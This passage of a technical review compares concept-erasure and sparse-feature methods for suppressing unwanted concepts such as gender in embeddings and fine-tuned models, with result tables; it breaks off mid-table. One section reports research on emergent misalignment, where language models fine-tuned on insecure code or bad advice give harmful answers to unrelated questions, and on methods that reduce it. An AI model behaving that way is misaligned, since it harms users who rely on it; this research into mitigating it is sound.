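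These results may understate what SAEs can do for a classifier. The SAE for the Swiss court decisions learned its 3,072 features from only about 4,200 embeddings, while SAEs for language models train on millions or billions of tokens. Nobody read the features, although being able to read them is the main attraction of SHIFT. The tasks were search and clustering, and a classifier head can learn to ignore a direction that distorts a search. Kiepura and colleagues also did not examine what happens when the unwanted concept is correlated with the content people search for.

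### "Human plus male" features

*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* presents Select-and-Project, another way to turn features into a direction. The paper uses this method to remove gender from CLIP's image embeddings, with an SAE that has 16,384 features. The SAE had no separate features for "male" and "female", only mixed ones that also represent human traits such as hair and eyes.

Write h for the human traits and g for the difference between male and female. The two features then point along h + g and h − g. Projecting out both removes h as well as g, because their sum is 2h. Subtracting one from the other gives

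(h + g) − (h − g) = 2g

and projecting out this single direction removes gender but keeps the human traits.

Select-and-Project finds the weights for this subtraction from images labelled by gender. It selects the 16 features whose encoder outputs differ most between men and women, then trains a logistic regression to predict gender from those outputs. It then adds up the features' encoder directions, weighted by the regression's coefficients, and projects the result out of every embedding. It uses encoder directions because the encoder detects the features.

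The main test uses CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Gender bias is the divergence between the gender balance of the top 500 search results and that of the whole dataset, so zero is ideal. Utility is the AUC for classifying hair colour in the group with the worst performance. All the sparse-feature methods in the table select features in the same way.

| Method | Gender bias | Hair-colour AUC, worst group |
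|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Dropping the features | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Projecting out their decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Projecting out their encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Weighted decoder direction | 0.099 | 0.752 |
| Weighted encoder direction (Select-and-Project) | 0.079 | 0.752 |
| Direction of an ordinary gender probe | 0.146 | 0.754 |

Weighting the features preserved almost all of the hair-colour information but reduced gender bias less. Select-and-Project cut the bias by 30%, whereas projecting out all 16 encoder directions cut it by 69%. Dropping the features left hair-colour classification little better than guessing.

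The ordinary probe made the bias worse. Select-and-Project also gets its direction from a linear probe, since a weighted sum of 16 dot products is itself a dot product, but this probe can use only the 16 selected features. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* argues that this restriction keeps the probe from relying on accidental correlations in the data. This explanation is plausible, and Select-and-Project has a large advantage over the ordinary probe.

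But an ordinary probe is a weak baseline, because projecting out its direction is one round of INLP, which often leaves much of a concept behind. Mean projection or LEACE could use the same gender labels and would be a much better comparison, but the paper tests neither. It does test BendVLM, which edits the text of the search query instead of the images. BendVLM alone lowered gender bias to 0.019, and the two methods together lowered it to 0.010.

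### Leakage to non-linear probes

LEACE guarantees nothing against non-linear predictors. In Kiepura and colleagues' results for the Swiss court decisions, LEACE with labels reduced a linear probe's AUC to 0.577, but an MLP still reached 0.923, compared with 0.838 after SAE-LEACE. For the Supreme Court cases, the MLP reached 0.880 after LEACE with labels and 0.797 after SAE-LEACE.

Most of the apparent advantage of sparse features seems to come from removing more of the embedding. With three languages, LEACE with labels changes only two dimensions, while SAE-LEACE changes 32. In the controls, an MLP scored almost as low with random features (0.842) as with SAE-LEACE, and lower with PCA when the change was equally large (0.817).

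Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, target non-linear leakage directly. Whereas LEACE equalises only the average embeddings of women and men, their method, LEOPARD, looks for a projection that makes the two whole distributions equal, so that no predictor of any kind could tell them apart. It measures the difference between the distributions as

MMD² = (average similarity of two women) + (average similarity of two men) − 2 × (average similarity of a woman and a man)

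where the similarity of two embeddings x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²). This is 1 if they are identical and approaches zero as they move apart, and σ sets how quickly it falls.

Suppose half the women are at −1 along some direction and half at 1, while all the men are at 0. Both groups average zero, so LEACE would change nothing, but the rule "woman if not near 0" classifies everyone correctly. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.57 among the women, 1 among the men and 0.61 between the groups, so MMD² = 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35. It would be zero only if the two distributions were the same. LEOPARD adjusts the projection by gradient descent to lower this number. The developer chooses in advance how many dimensions to keep. The stronger, "cascaded" version applies a form of LEACE first.

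The table shows results for 768-dimensional BERT embeddings of the biographies from De-Arteaga and colleagues. The probes are MLPs. FaRM and KRaM are earlier non-linear erasers that train a neural network to transform the embeddings.

| Method | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD (cascaded), keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
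| LEOPARD (cascaded), keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Even with the best of these settings, bringing gender prediction close to chance lowered accuracy on profession by 14.5 points. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE on similar embeddings to stop only linear probes from predicting gender, accuracy on profession fell by 2 points. Some of the extra loss is unavoidable, because a person's profession is itself evidence of their gender.

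Saillenfest and Lemberger also trained non-linear heads on the edited embeddings. Keeping 250 dimensions reduced the typical gap between women and men in how often their professions were correctly identified from 0.156 to 0.106, but it also lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 70.1%. A developer who only wants a fairer classifier may not think the smaller gap justifies the loss of accuracy.

LEOPARD doesn't always beat the other non-linear erasers. On tweets, where the unwanted concept was race, FaRM and KRaM left less leakage and kept sentiment accuracy higher. LEOPARD also takes more computation than LEACE because it compares every pair of embeddings in a batch. For the biographies, Saillenfest and Lemberger used batches of at least 8,192, or at least about 34 million pairs per training step.

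### Tests on trained classifiers

Pont and Garth ran the broadest recent comparison of erasers on trained classifiers. They tested seven, each with settings that left very little linear leakage. The table shows worst-group accuracy for five of the seven. The first dataset contains photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, and the unwanted concept is the background. The others contain biographies of surgeons and nurses, where the unwanted concept is gender; tweets that may mention another user, where it is the author's dialect; and online comments from the Jigsaw dataset.

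| Method | Birds | Biographies | Tweets | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 56.5% | 78.8% | 39.2% | 53.3% |
| INLP | 27.9% | 59.5% | 52.1% | 55.6% |
| LEACE | 13.7% | 59.5% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| RLACE | 14.6% | 59.5% | 50.8% | 53.3% |
| KRaM | 9.1% | 44.0% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| LEOPARD | 13.7% | 59.5% | 50.0% | 52.6% |
| Disentangling, then LEACE | 74.5% | 81.6% | 58.0% | 60.6% |

The choice of eraser mattered much less than the dataset. All the erasers helped on tweets but did serious harm on birds and biographies, where the unwanted concept strongly predicts the label. INLP did better than LEACE on birds but still halved the original worst-group accuracy.

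The last row shows Pont and Garth's own method, which prepares the embeddings before erasure. It measures how much erasing the concept would interfere with the task:

interference = 1 − (task score after erasure) / (task score before erasure)

The task score is how much better a probe predicts the task label than a constant guess. Interference is the fraction of that score lost to erasure, so a drop from 0.60 to 0.15 gives an interference of 0.75. The method learns a transformation of the embeddings that reduces interference, then applies an ordinary eraser. This raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.9 points across all seven erasers and four datasets. The method needs task labels as well as concept labels, but anyone training a classifier already has task labels.

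*UNMASK* (2026) looked for misleading shortcuts in a BERT classifier that predicts whether film reviews are positive. It deliberately applied eight remedies to eight suspected shortcuts that had turned out not to drive the classifier's predictions. Seven of the remedies changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. LEACE lowered it from 92.1% to 72.2%, because it erased sentiment information that the classifier relied on. The result comes from one model and one random seed, but it suggests that LEACE does more damage than the other methods if the developer picks the wrong concept.

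None of these classifier tests includes sparse features, and the tests of sparse features on classifiers leave out modern concept-erasure methods. In a typical example, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* raised worst-group accuracy on one image task from 77.8% to 83.3% by dropping features at a single layer. The controls were random features and individual neurons. The table lists the main tests of both kinds of method.

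| Test | Sparse-feature methods | Concept erasure | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Dropping | None | Classifying biographies |
| Wu and colleagues | Dropping, weight penalty | None | Classifying text |
| *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* | Dropping | None | Classifying images |
| *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* | Dropping, projection | Direction of a linear probe | Image search, hair colour |
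| Kiepura and colleagues | SAE-LEACE, projection | LEACE | Document search and clustering |
| Pont and Garth | None | Seven erasers | Classifying images and text |
| *UNMASK* | None | LEACE | Classifying text |

Comparing results across these papers doesn't show which method works better, even though several of them use the same biographies. For example, a difference in worst-group accuracy between Marks and colleagues' experiment and Pont and Garth's could come from the language model, the professions or the training data as easily as from the method.

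## What happens when the unwanted concept is correlated with the task?

In Pont and Garth's tests, erasers did serious harm on the datasets where the unwanted concept strongly predicts the label. Those erasers are designed to hide the concept across the whole population. If most nurses in the training data are women, whatever predicts "nurse" also predicts gender, so hiding gender this way removes or distorts evidence about the job. Developers can avoid this by hiding gender only among people with the same job, retraining the head on balanced groups, or dropping sparse features chosen for their meaning. If gender and job are perfectly correlated, the labels can't be used to distinguish them, and a person has to judge which features are unwanted.

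### The cost of erasure as the correlation rises

In 2024, Holstege and colleagues measured the damage on Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds in which the background is the unwanted concept. They built training sets in which the background matched the bird in 50% to 90% of the photographs, and tested on photographs without that correlation. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Background matches bird in training | No remedy | LEACE |
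|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.3% | 87.6% |
| 60% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| 70% | 83.6% | 81.0% |
| 80% | 81.7% | 73.7% |
| 90% | 72.4% | 61.1% |

LEACE helped slightly at 60% and did harm at 70% and above. At 90%, the head without a remedy was right on 98% and 92% of the two groups that fit the training pattern, such as landbirds on land, but on only 77% and 73% of the two that don't. After LEACE, the head was right on 61% and 79% of the groups that fit the pattern, and on 91% and 95% of the others. It now used a water background as evidence for a landbird, just as the head in the earlier worked example used gender with the opposite sign.

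### SPLINCE

LEACE makes the smallest change that guards the concept, but even a small change can remove most of what the head needs. SPLINCE, which Holstege and colleagues published in 2025 (some versions call it SPLICE), therefore adds a condition. With z for the concept, y for the task label and P for the matrix that edits the embeddings, it requires

P Cov(x, z) = 0

P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

The upper condition is linear guardedness. The lower one keeps the embedding's covariance with the task label exactly as it was, in direction as well as size. Among all the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one with the smallest mean squared change:

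P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

W whitens the embeddings and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The columns of U span every direction perpendicular to the whitened concept covariance. The columns of V span the whitened task covariance and every direction perpendicular to both covariances. If V equals U, the formula reduces to LEACE. Otherwise the projection is oblique even in the whitened space. It moves each whitened embedding along the concept covariance until it reaches the subspace spanned by V. No such projection exists if the two covariances are parallel, because P would have to delete and preserve the same direction.

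The worked example with two coordinates shows what the added condition achieves. When 90% of people fit the pattern of female nurses and male professors, the embedding's covariance is (1.48, 0.64) with gender and (1.4, 0.8) with the job. These directions are only about 6 degrees apart. SPLINCE turns every embedding into

2.78(m − 0.8g) × (1.4, 0.8)

where m is the job and g is gender. The covariance with the job is back to (1.4, 0.8), but the embedding still contains only m − 0.8g, as it does after LEACE. SPLINCE amplifies that signal without recovering any of the lost information about the job.

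The shrinkage that SPLINCE corrects is large on real biographies. When 90% of the people were either male professors or women in other jobs, LEACE left 7% of the squared length of the profession covariance, and SAL left 0.1%.

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE, LEACE and SAL at increasing levels of correlation. One task was to decide whether a biography described a professor, with gender as the unwanted concept. The other was to detect toxic comments in English, German and French, with language as the unwanted concept. At the strongest correlation, 1,500 of the 1,666 English training comments were toxic, compared with 83 of 833 in each of the other languages. The test sets had no such correlation. As the correlation rose, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed the other two methods in both overall and worst-group accuracy.

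As the same-subspace theorem implies, this advantage depends on the L2 penalty in the retrained head, which discourages the large weights needed to use a weak signal. It also depends on how strongly the concept is correlated with the task. On the full set of 28 professions, the three methods were equally accurate after retraining and about equally fair. The gap between men and women in how often the head correctly identified their profession was 12.9 points after SAL, 13.1 after LEACE and 13.3 after SPLINCE, compared with 14.2 without erasure. Holstege and colleagues suggest that gender may be too weakly related to most of these professions for the choice of method to matter.

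The choice of erasure method matters more when the later layers can't be retrained, as in a language model. Holstege and colleagues tested how stereotypes and facts about a profession affected whether Llama models continued prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" with "he" or "she". Each profession had a stereotype score and a factual score (a waitress is female by definition). In Llama 2 7B, a one-point rise in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7. The multiplier fell to 5.9 after SAL and 12.1 after LEACE, but rose to 24.3 after SPLINCE, so the model relied on the facts more than it had originally. All three methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes. SPLINCE can also distort embeddings badly. On another test of gender stereotypes, the model's accuracy fell as Holstege and colleagues applied SPLINCE to more layers.

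### The incompatibility theorem

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compare two goals for concept erasure. Population-wide guardedness, which LEACE aims for, means that no linear predictor of gender beats a constant guess across the whole population. Guardedness within each class means that no linear predictor of gender beats a constant guess among nurses alone or among professors alone. They prove that if gender and job are associated, no erasure formula can meet both goals and leave any linear signal about the job in the embeddings.

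The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose a linear score reveals nothing about gender among people with the same job. Nurses then have some average score s₁ and professors some average s₀, whatever their gender.
2. Let π_w be the share of women who are nurses and π_m the share of men. The average woman's score is s₀ + π_w(s₁ − s₀), and the average man's is s₀ + π_m(s₁ − s₀).
3. The gap between women and men is therefore (π_w − π_m)(s₁ − s₀).
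4. Population-wide guardedness requires this gap to be zero. Since π_w and π_m differ, s₁ must equal s₀, and the score does not separate nurses from professors.

Suppose 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses, and a score gives every nurse 1 and every professor −1. Women then average 0.8 and men −0.8. To make these averages equal while keeping the information about occupation, the score has to differ between women and men with the same job, for example by subtracting 0.8 from every woman's score and adding 0.8 to every man's. This reversed use of gender therefore follows from population-wide guardedness, so SPLINCE cannot avoid it.

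The same conflict applies to non-linear erasers. If an edited embedding is completely independent of gender but still carries information about the job, anyone who knows the job can learn something about gender from it. Research on fair classification had already established this as the conflict between independence and separation.

Population-wide erasure can fail to protect people even when the concept is uncorrelated with the task. For example, an embedding might record only whether a person belongs to one group, female nurses and male professors, or the other, male nurses and female professors. If gender and job are independent, and both genders and both jobs are equally common, the embedding alone reveals nothing about gender. But anyone who also knows the person's job can work out their gender with certainty.

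### What the job alone reveals

Someone who knows that a person is a nurse can guess that the person is a woman without seeing an embedding. He et al. call this imputation. They distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is the extra information the embedding gives about gender when the job is already known. Erasing gender from the embedding cannot prevent imputation by someone who has the job labels, and someone with a useful job classifier can make much the same guess from its predictions.

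They measure both with AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random woman above a random man. From the job alone, the best possible AUC is

0.5 + |π_w − π_m| / 2

which is 0.9 in the example with 90% and 10%. To measure conditional leakage, they tell the predictor everyone's job and compare only women and men who share one. An AUC of 0.5 then means that this predictor gains nothing from the embedding. This answers Kumar and colleagues' objection that a probe for gender may succeed merely by recognising the profession.

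An ordinary leakage test can miss conditional leakage, where gender can still be predicted among people with the same job. A linear probe is certain to do no better than guessing on the data used to fit LEACE, so that result is not evidence about other data or about people within one class. Conditional leakage is also possible when a probe predicts gender less accurately than the job label alone does, because erasure may have spoiled the probe's comparisons between nurses and professors while leaving it able to tell female nurses from male ones.

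### Task-conditional LEACE

The covariance that LEACE removes has separate parts:

Cov(x, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of nurses. Among nurses, c₁ is the embedding's covariance with gender, μ₁ is the average embedding, and ρ₁ is the average value of z. The same quantities among professors are c₀, μ₀ and ρ₀. The terms with c₀ and c₁ come from differences between women and men in the same job, and the last term comes from the difference between the jobs.

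In the worked example, gender differences within professions account for only (0.36, 0) of the total (1.48, 0.64). The other (1.12, 0.64) comes from the professions themselves, so most of what LEACE treats as gender is profession.

He et al.'s task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) removes c₀ and c₁ and leaves the last term unchanged. It is ordinary LEACE with two columns in place of the concept. One column contains each nurse's gender minus the nurses' average, with zeros for professors, and the other is the same with the jobs swapped. TC-LEACE removes at most two directions and guarantees linear guardedness within each job on the data used to fit it. Fitting requires gender and job labels for every example and both genders in each job, but the fitted formula applies to new embeddings without labels.

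### Chest radiographs

He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the concept to hide was a chest tube, which shows that the patient has had treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone predicts a tube with an AUC of 0.886. The embeddings in the table come from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs. For the tube, the table gives the AUC of whichever predictor did better on validation data, a logistic regression or an MLP.

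| AUC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's score by 0.176 and TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042, so changing the target recovered 76% of the lost utility. Leakage within diagnoses was about the same. The probe scored 0.804 after LEACE, below the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone, so comparing those two numbers would wrongly suggest that the embeddings add nothing.

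LEACE also produced the reversal that the theorem predicts. In the original embeddings, the linear probe separated pneumothoraces with a tube from images with neither more easily than it separated pneumothoraces without a tube (0.949 against 0.886). After LEACE, the cases with a tube were much harder to separate than those without (0.614 against 0.808). TC-LEACE scored 0.887 with a tube and 0.854 without. Since it also beat LEACE on the cases without a tube, its advantage doesn't come only from letting the probe use the tube as a shortcut.

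Neither method stopped the MLP from detecting tubes. The guarantee is also weak in practice for images without a pneumothorax, because only about 100 of the ones used to fit the eraser showed a tube. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same images they released, a linear predictor given the diagnosis still detected tubes after LEACE, with AUCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two classes. After TC-LEACE, it performed at chance (0.502 and 0.483).

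An older defence made tubes easier to detect. It subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube from the embedding of every image that shows one. Most of that difference reflects the diagnosis, so the subtraction moves tube images away from others with the same diagnosis. An MLP's AUC for detecting tubes within diagnoses rose from 0.877 to 0.944.

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

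Measuring how the effects depend on the correlation requires more than one pair of labels, so He et al. used 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, such as smiling and high cheekbones. They treated one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept to hide, using embeddings from four general-purpose image models. After LEACE, the AUC for the hidden attribute within task classes was still 0.86 to 0.90, and 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained. Most of the remaining leakage was non-linear. For CLIP, a logistic regression given the task label reached an AUC of only 0.579.

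The loss of utility depended heavily on how strongly the concept was correlated with the task. For the most strongly correlated third of the pairs, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused on comparisons between groups. It performed almost the same as LEACE in the middle third and very slightly worse in the weakest third, perhaps because it removes two directions where LEACE removes one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement over LEACE was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

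A developer can estimate the cost of LEACE before using it. Suppose a score separates nurses from professors by t standard deviations within each gender, and that scores follow a normal distribution. With D = π_w − π_m, the AUC for female nurses against male professors after erasure is

Φ((1 − D)t / √2)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. For t = 2, this is 0.92 if D = 0 and 0.61 if D = 0.8. For male nurses against female professors, 1 + D replaces 1 − D, and the AUC rises to 0.99. The net effect is a loss because the pairs that fit the pattern are more common. On CelebA, predictions of this kind from the original embeddings explained 92% to 96% of the variation in the loss between pairs.

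### Retraining the head on balanced groups

A developer who only wants the head to ignore gender doesn't have to edit the embeddings. Last-layer retraining freezes the network and trains a new head on examples the network has not seen. In its best-known form, deep feature reweighting, those examples include equal numbers of female nurses, male nurses, female professors and male professors. Gender then does not predict the job, so the head gains little from using it.

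Some researchers had found that retraining helped even when the new examples were as unbalanced as the old ones. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested their first hypothesis, that training collapses each class's embeddings to a single point dominated by the majority group, while the embeddings of new examples stay spread out. They found no such collapse on four standard datasets within the usual training time.

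Hill and colleagues then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the network's training data and for the new examples. Retraining brought significant gains only when the new examples were better balanced than the training data. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the worst-group accuracy of retrained heads correlated above 0.9 with that of whole networks trained on data with the same balance as the new examples. They conclude that better balance explains most of the benefit of retraining. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

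Methods that need fewer group labels also balance the groups, but less directly. Automatic feature reweighting weights each example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with p = 0.9. If the network relies on gender, the examples with low p are mostly female professors and male nurses.

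Holstege and colleagues compared retraining with their 2024 erasure method, which fits perpendicular probes for the concept and the task. The table shows worst-group accuracy when 90% and 95% of the training examples follow the correlation between the concept and the task. For CelebA, the task is hair colour and the unwanted concept is gender.

| Method | Waterbirds, 90% / 95% | CelebA, 90% / 95% |
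|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular probes | 87.8% / 83.3% | 74.4% / 71.1% |
| Retraining, groups sampled equally | 87.6% / 86.4% | 77.9% / 76.2% |
| Retraining, every group cut to the size of the smallest | 78.3% / 75.4% | 75.5% / 74.6% |
| Retraining, minimising the worst group's loss | 85.9% / 85.1% | 75.8% / 69.4% |
| Retraining, extra weight on earlier mistakes | 74.9% / 62.7% | 63.4% / 50.2% |

Sampling the groups equally was the best method in three of the four columns and nearly tied for best in the other. It is simpler than TC-LEACE and needs much the same labels. A developer who controls the head and has those labels therefore has little reason to erase anything, although retraining does not improve privacy.

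### Features chosen by meaning

Dropping a sparse feature can have much the same effect as TC-LEACE, and it doesn't require gender labels. In the worked example, women and men with the same job differ only along (1, 0), which is both the direction TC-LEACE removes and the decoder direction of a clean gender feature. The developer picks the feature because it responds to female-related words, so a stronger correlation in the classifier's training data does not tilt the direction towards profession. The same applies to penalising the head's alignment with that feature.

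Dropping gender features avoids harming profession classification only if the SAE has separate features for gender and profession. Choosing features by their correlation with gender in skewed data would also remove profession information, as LEACE does. Unlike TC-LEACE, dropping features gives no guarantee about how much gender information remains within each profession, so the developer has to measure this conditional leakage.

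The SHIFT experiments on biographies used only perfectly correlated training data, so they don't show how dropping features compares with TC-LEACE or balanced retraining when all three are possible, for example when the correlation holds for 90% of people.

### Perfect correlation

If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, the methods that rely on labels fail. LEACE erases profession along with gender, and SPLINCE has no solution because the two covariances are identical. Gender does not vary among people with the same job, so c₀ and c₁ are zero and TC-LEACE removes nothing. Balanced retraining is impossible because there are no female professors or male nurses to sample. All of these methods could work if labelled biographies of female professors and male nurses were available from another source.

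SHIFT worked without such biographies because it used information that the labels lacked. Its SAEs had learned from general text, and a person decided which features were unwanted.

The skewed data can't show whether that decision is right, and some cases are hard. For example, a feature for maternity wards would be evidence of nursing and also, in many biographies, of being a woman. The right decision can also depend on what the classifier is for. A tool that searches radiographs for untreated pneumothoraces should ignore chest tubes, but one that counts past cases in an archive could reasonably use them.

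## Can unwanted features be suppressed while a whole network is trained?

Most of the methods so far work on frozen embeddings. If the network that produces the embeddings is also trained, it can learn to encode an unwanted concept outside the directions the developer has blocked. Several methods still suppress unwanted concepts in short training runs, though task performance often drops somewhat. In longer runs, the concept has sometimes reappeared in other directions.

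### How a network gets round a ban

Suppose a hidden layer has two coordinates, g for gender and m for the job, and the developer prevents the head from using the gender direction (1, 0). If the earlier layers are frozen, the head's score can depend only on m. But if they are also training, they can change the second coordinate to m + 0.5g. The head still gives the first coordinate no weight, but its score now depends on gender. Training favours this change whenever gender helps predict the skewed labels.

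Later layers can also learn to recover a concept that was removed from an earlier one. If the developer projects gender out of layer 10, words such as "husband" may still have left traces there in other directions, and layer 11 can learn to infer gender from those traces.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It has three steps:

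1. Find directions in the model's hidden layers that carry the unwanted concept. These can be sparse features or principal components.
2. Fine-tune the model while projecting those directions out of its hidden vectors.
3. Remove the projection and run the model normally.

If the columns of V are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, the projection changes a hidden vector h to

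h − VVᵀh

The loss no longer depends on the part of h along V, so its gradient there is zero. Training therefore doesn't push the model to rely more on those directions, and the model has to fit the data in some other way. After training, the model can use those directions again as it did before. SHIFT instead drops its features permanently and retrains only the head.

The workshop paper *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation* tested the method with sparse features on two tasks in which more than one rule fits the training data. One task contained a spurious correlation with gender. The other was a multiple-choice task in which the model had to learn to answer the intended question and ignore others. The method produced the intended behaviour in 13 of 17 cases. Removing random features did much worse.

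Later tests address emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The unwanted concept is something like a malicious character. This test is unusually hard because the intended task is still to write insecure code, which overlaps in meaning with the unwanted concept.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares CAFT with the paper's own method, GRASP, on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The table shows what share of coherent answers to general questions were misaligned and what share of code completions were vulnerable. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

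| Method | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code (the task) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

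CAFT removed most of the misalignment with principal components but only 40% of it with sparse features. The original model already wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time. Measured above that baseline, the two versions kept 83% and 88% of what fine-tuning had taught. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that CAFT reduced misalignment about tenfold on the two models tested. It also notes that the sparse-feature version needs an SAE, and a person to interpret its features, for every new model.

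GRASP changes the gradients instead of the hidden vectors. It first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest single pattern in the change to each weight matrix, which consists of an input direction v and an output direction u. It then discards that model and starts again, subtracting from every gradient G its component along the pattern:

G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ

The model can keep using what it already represented along these directions, but fine-tuning can't add to it. GRASP needs no labels, but it assumes that the unwanted concept causes the strongest pattern in the weight change. If the task caused that pattern, GRASP would suppress what the model learns for the task.

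Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tested a CAFT-style projection, using GRASP's directions, on two other problems. When the model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the projection lowered misalignment from 2.7% to 1.3%, compared with 0.5% for GRASP. When the model was fine-tuned on financial posts that leaned politically right, the projection barely helped. Fine-tuning alone raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other subjects from 0.336 to 0.473, and the projection lowered it only to 0.459, compared with 0.397 for GRASP. CAFT would have chosen its own directions, so these weaker results may come from the directions used rather than from projecting during training.

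### The cost and timing of projection

Projection can also remove behaviour that the model is being trained to learn. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same answers, presented as written by either a reckless or a cautious speaker. The differences between the resulting hidden vectors were used to find a small set of directions. Projecting these out during fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while projecting out random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0. Both results depend on the same judge's alignment ratings, so they are not independent.

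The projection worked much less well when it was applied only after training, while the model generated answers. It removed 36% of the misalignment. The difference was larger in *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), where setting four sparse features to zero during generation left an unwanted behaviour at 88%, but fine-tuning with the features at zero eliminated it.

Nadaf also projected the same directions out of the weight gradients, but this made almost no difference (26.6% against 26.7%). GRASP also works on gradients, but it takes its directions from the weight change itself. So a direction that represents a concept in the hidden vectors may be the wrong one to block in the weights.

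### Concept scrubbing

The erasure counterpart is concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduced for language models. It applies the LEACE formula at every layer to stop later layers from recovering the concept linearly. Erasing a concept at one layer changes the inputs to all later layers, so scrubbing fits an eraser for the first layer, applies it, and runs the edited vectors through that layer before fitting the next eraser.

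Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven models and measured how well they then predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). LLaMA 7B's score rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Three of the four Pythia models became worse than a predictor that uses only how common each token is. The models evidently depend heavily on linear information about parts of speech. Developers therefore risk ruining a network if they scrub a concept it needs.

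The models stayed frozen, so the experiment doesn't show whether scrubbing would work during training. The erasers depend on the averages and covariances of the network's hidden vectors, so they would have to change as the network changed. Belrose and colleagues suggest trying scrubbing during training, but leave open whether the network would learn to encode the concept non-linearly, in a form the erasers don't remove.

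### Gradient penalties along a concept direction

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, extend the weight penalty to networks with non-linear layers above the embedding. Their method, RR-ClArC, adds this term to the loss for each image:

(∇ₐf(a) · h)²

Here a is the image's vector at a chosen hidden layer, f is the rest of the network, and h is the concept direction. The gradient ∇ₐf(a) measures how the output responds to small changes in a, so the penalty is zero if a small step along h leaves the output unchanged.

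For a linear head, f(a) = θ·a, the gradient is θ for every image, so the penalty is (θ·h)², a squared version of the penalty on one unwanted feature. In a non-linear network, the gradient differs between images and describes only the effect of small changes in a. For example, if the output is ReLU(a₁ − 1) and an image has a₁ = 0.5, the gradient is zero, but raising a₁ to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

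The penalty can also apply to a single class. In one experiment, Dreyer and colleagues trained a network not to use timestamps to recognise a tench (a fish), while still letting it use them to recognise a digital clock. Projecting timestamps out would have affected both classes.

Here, h is the covariance direction of the concept. In VGG-16, an image-classification network, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average shift caused by inserting the concept into images, while the weights of ordinary probes had similarities below 0.6.

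The tests used four image datasets, three of them with an artificial cue added to one class in training. The table shows VGG-16's accuracy on ordinary images, then on images that all contain the cue.

| Method | Bone age (brightness) | Skin lesions (hidden pixel pattern) | ImageNet (timestamp) | Hair colour (collar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 78.8% / 49.8% | 76.2% / 34.9% | 68.7% / 43.5% | 93.7% / 82.8% |
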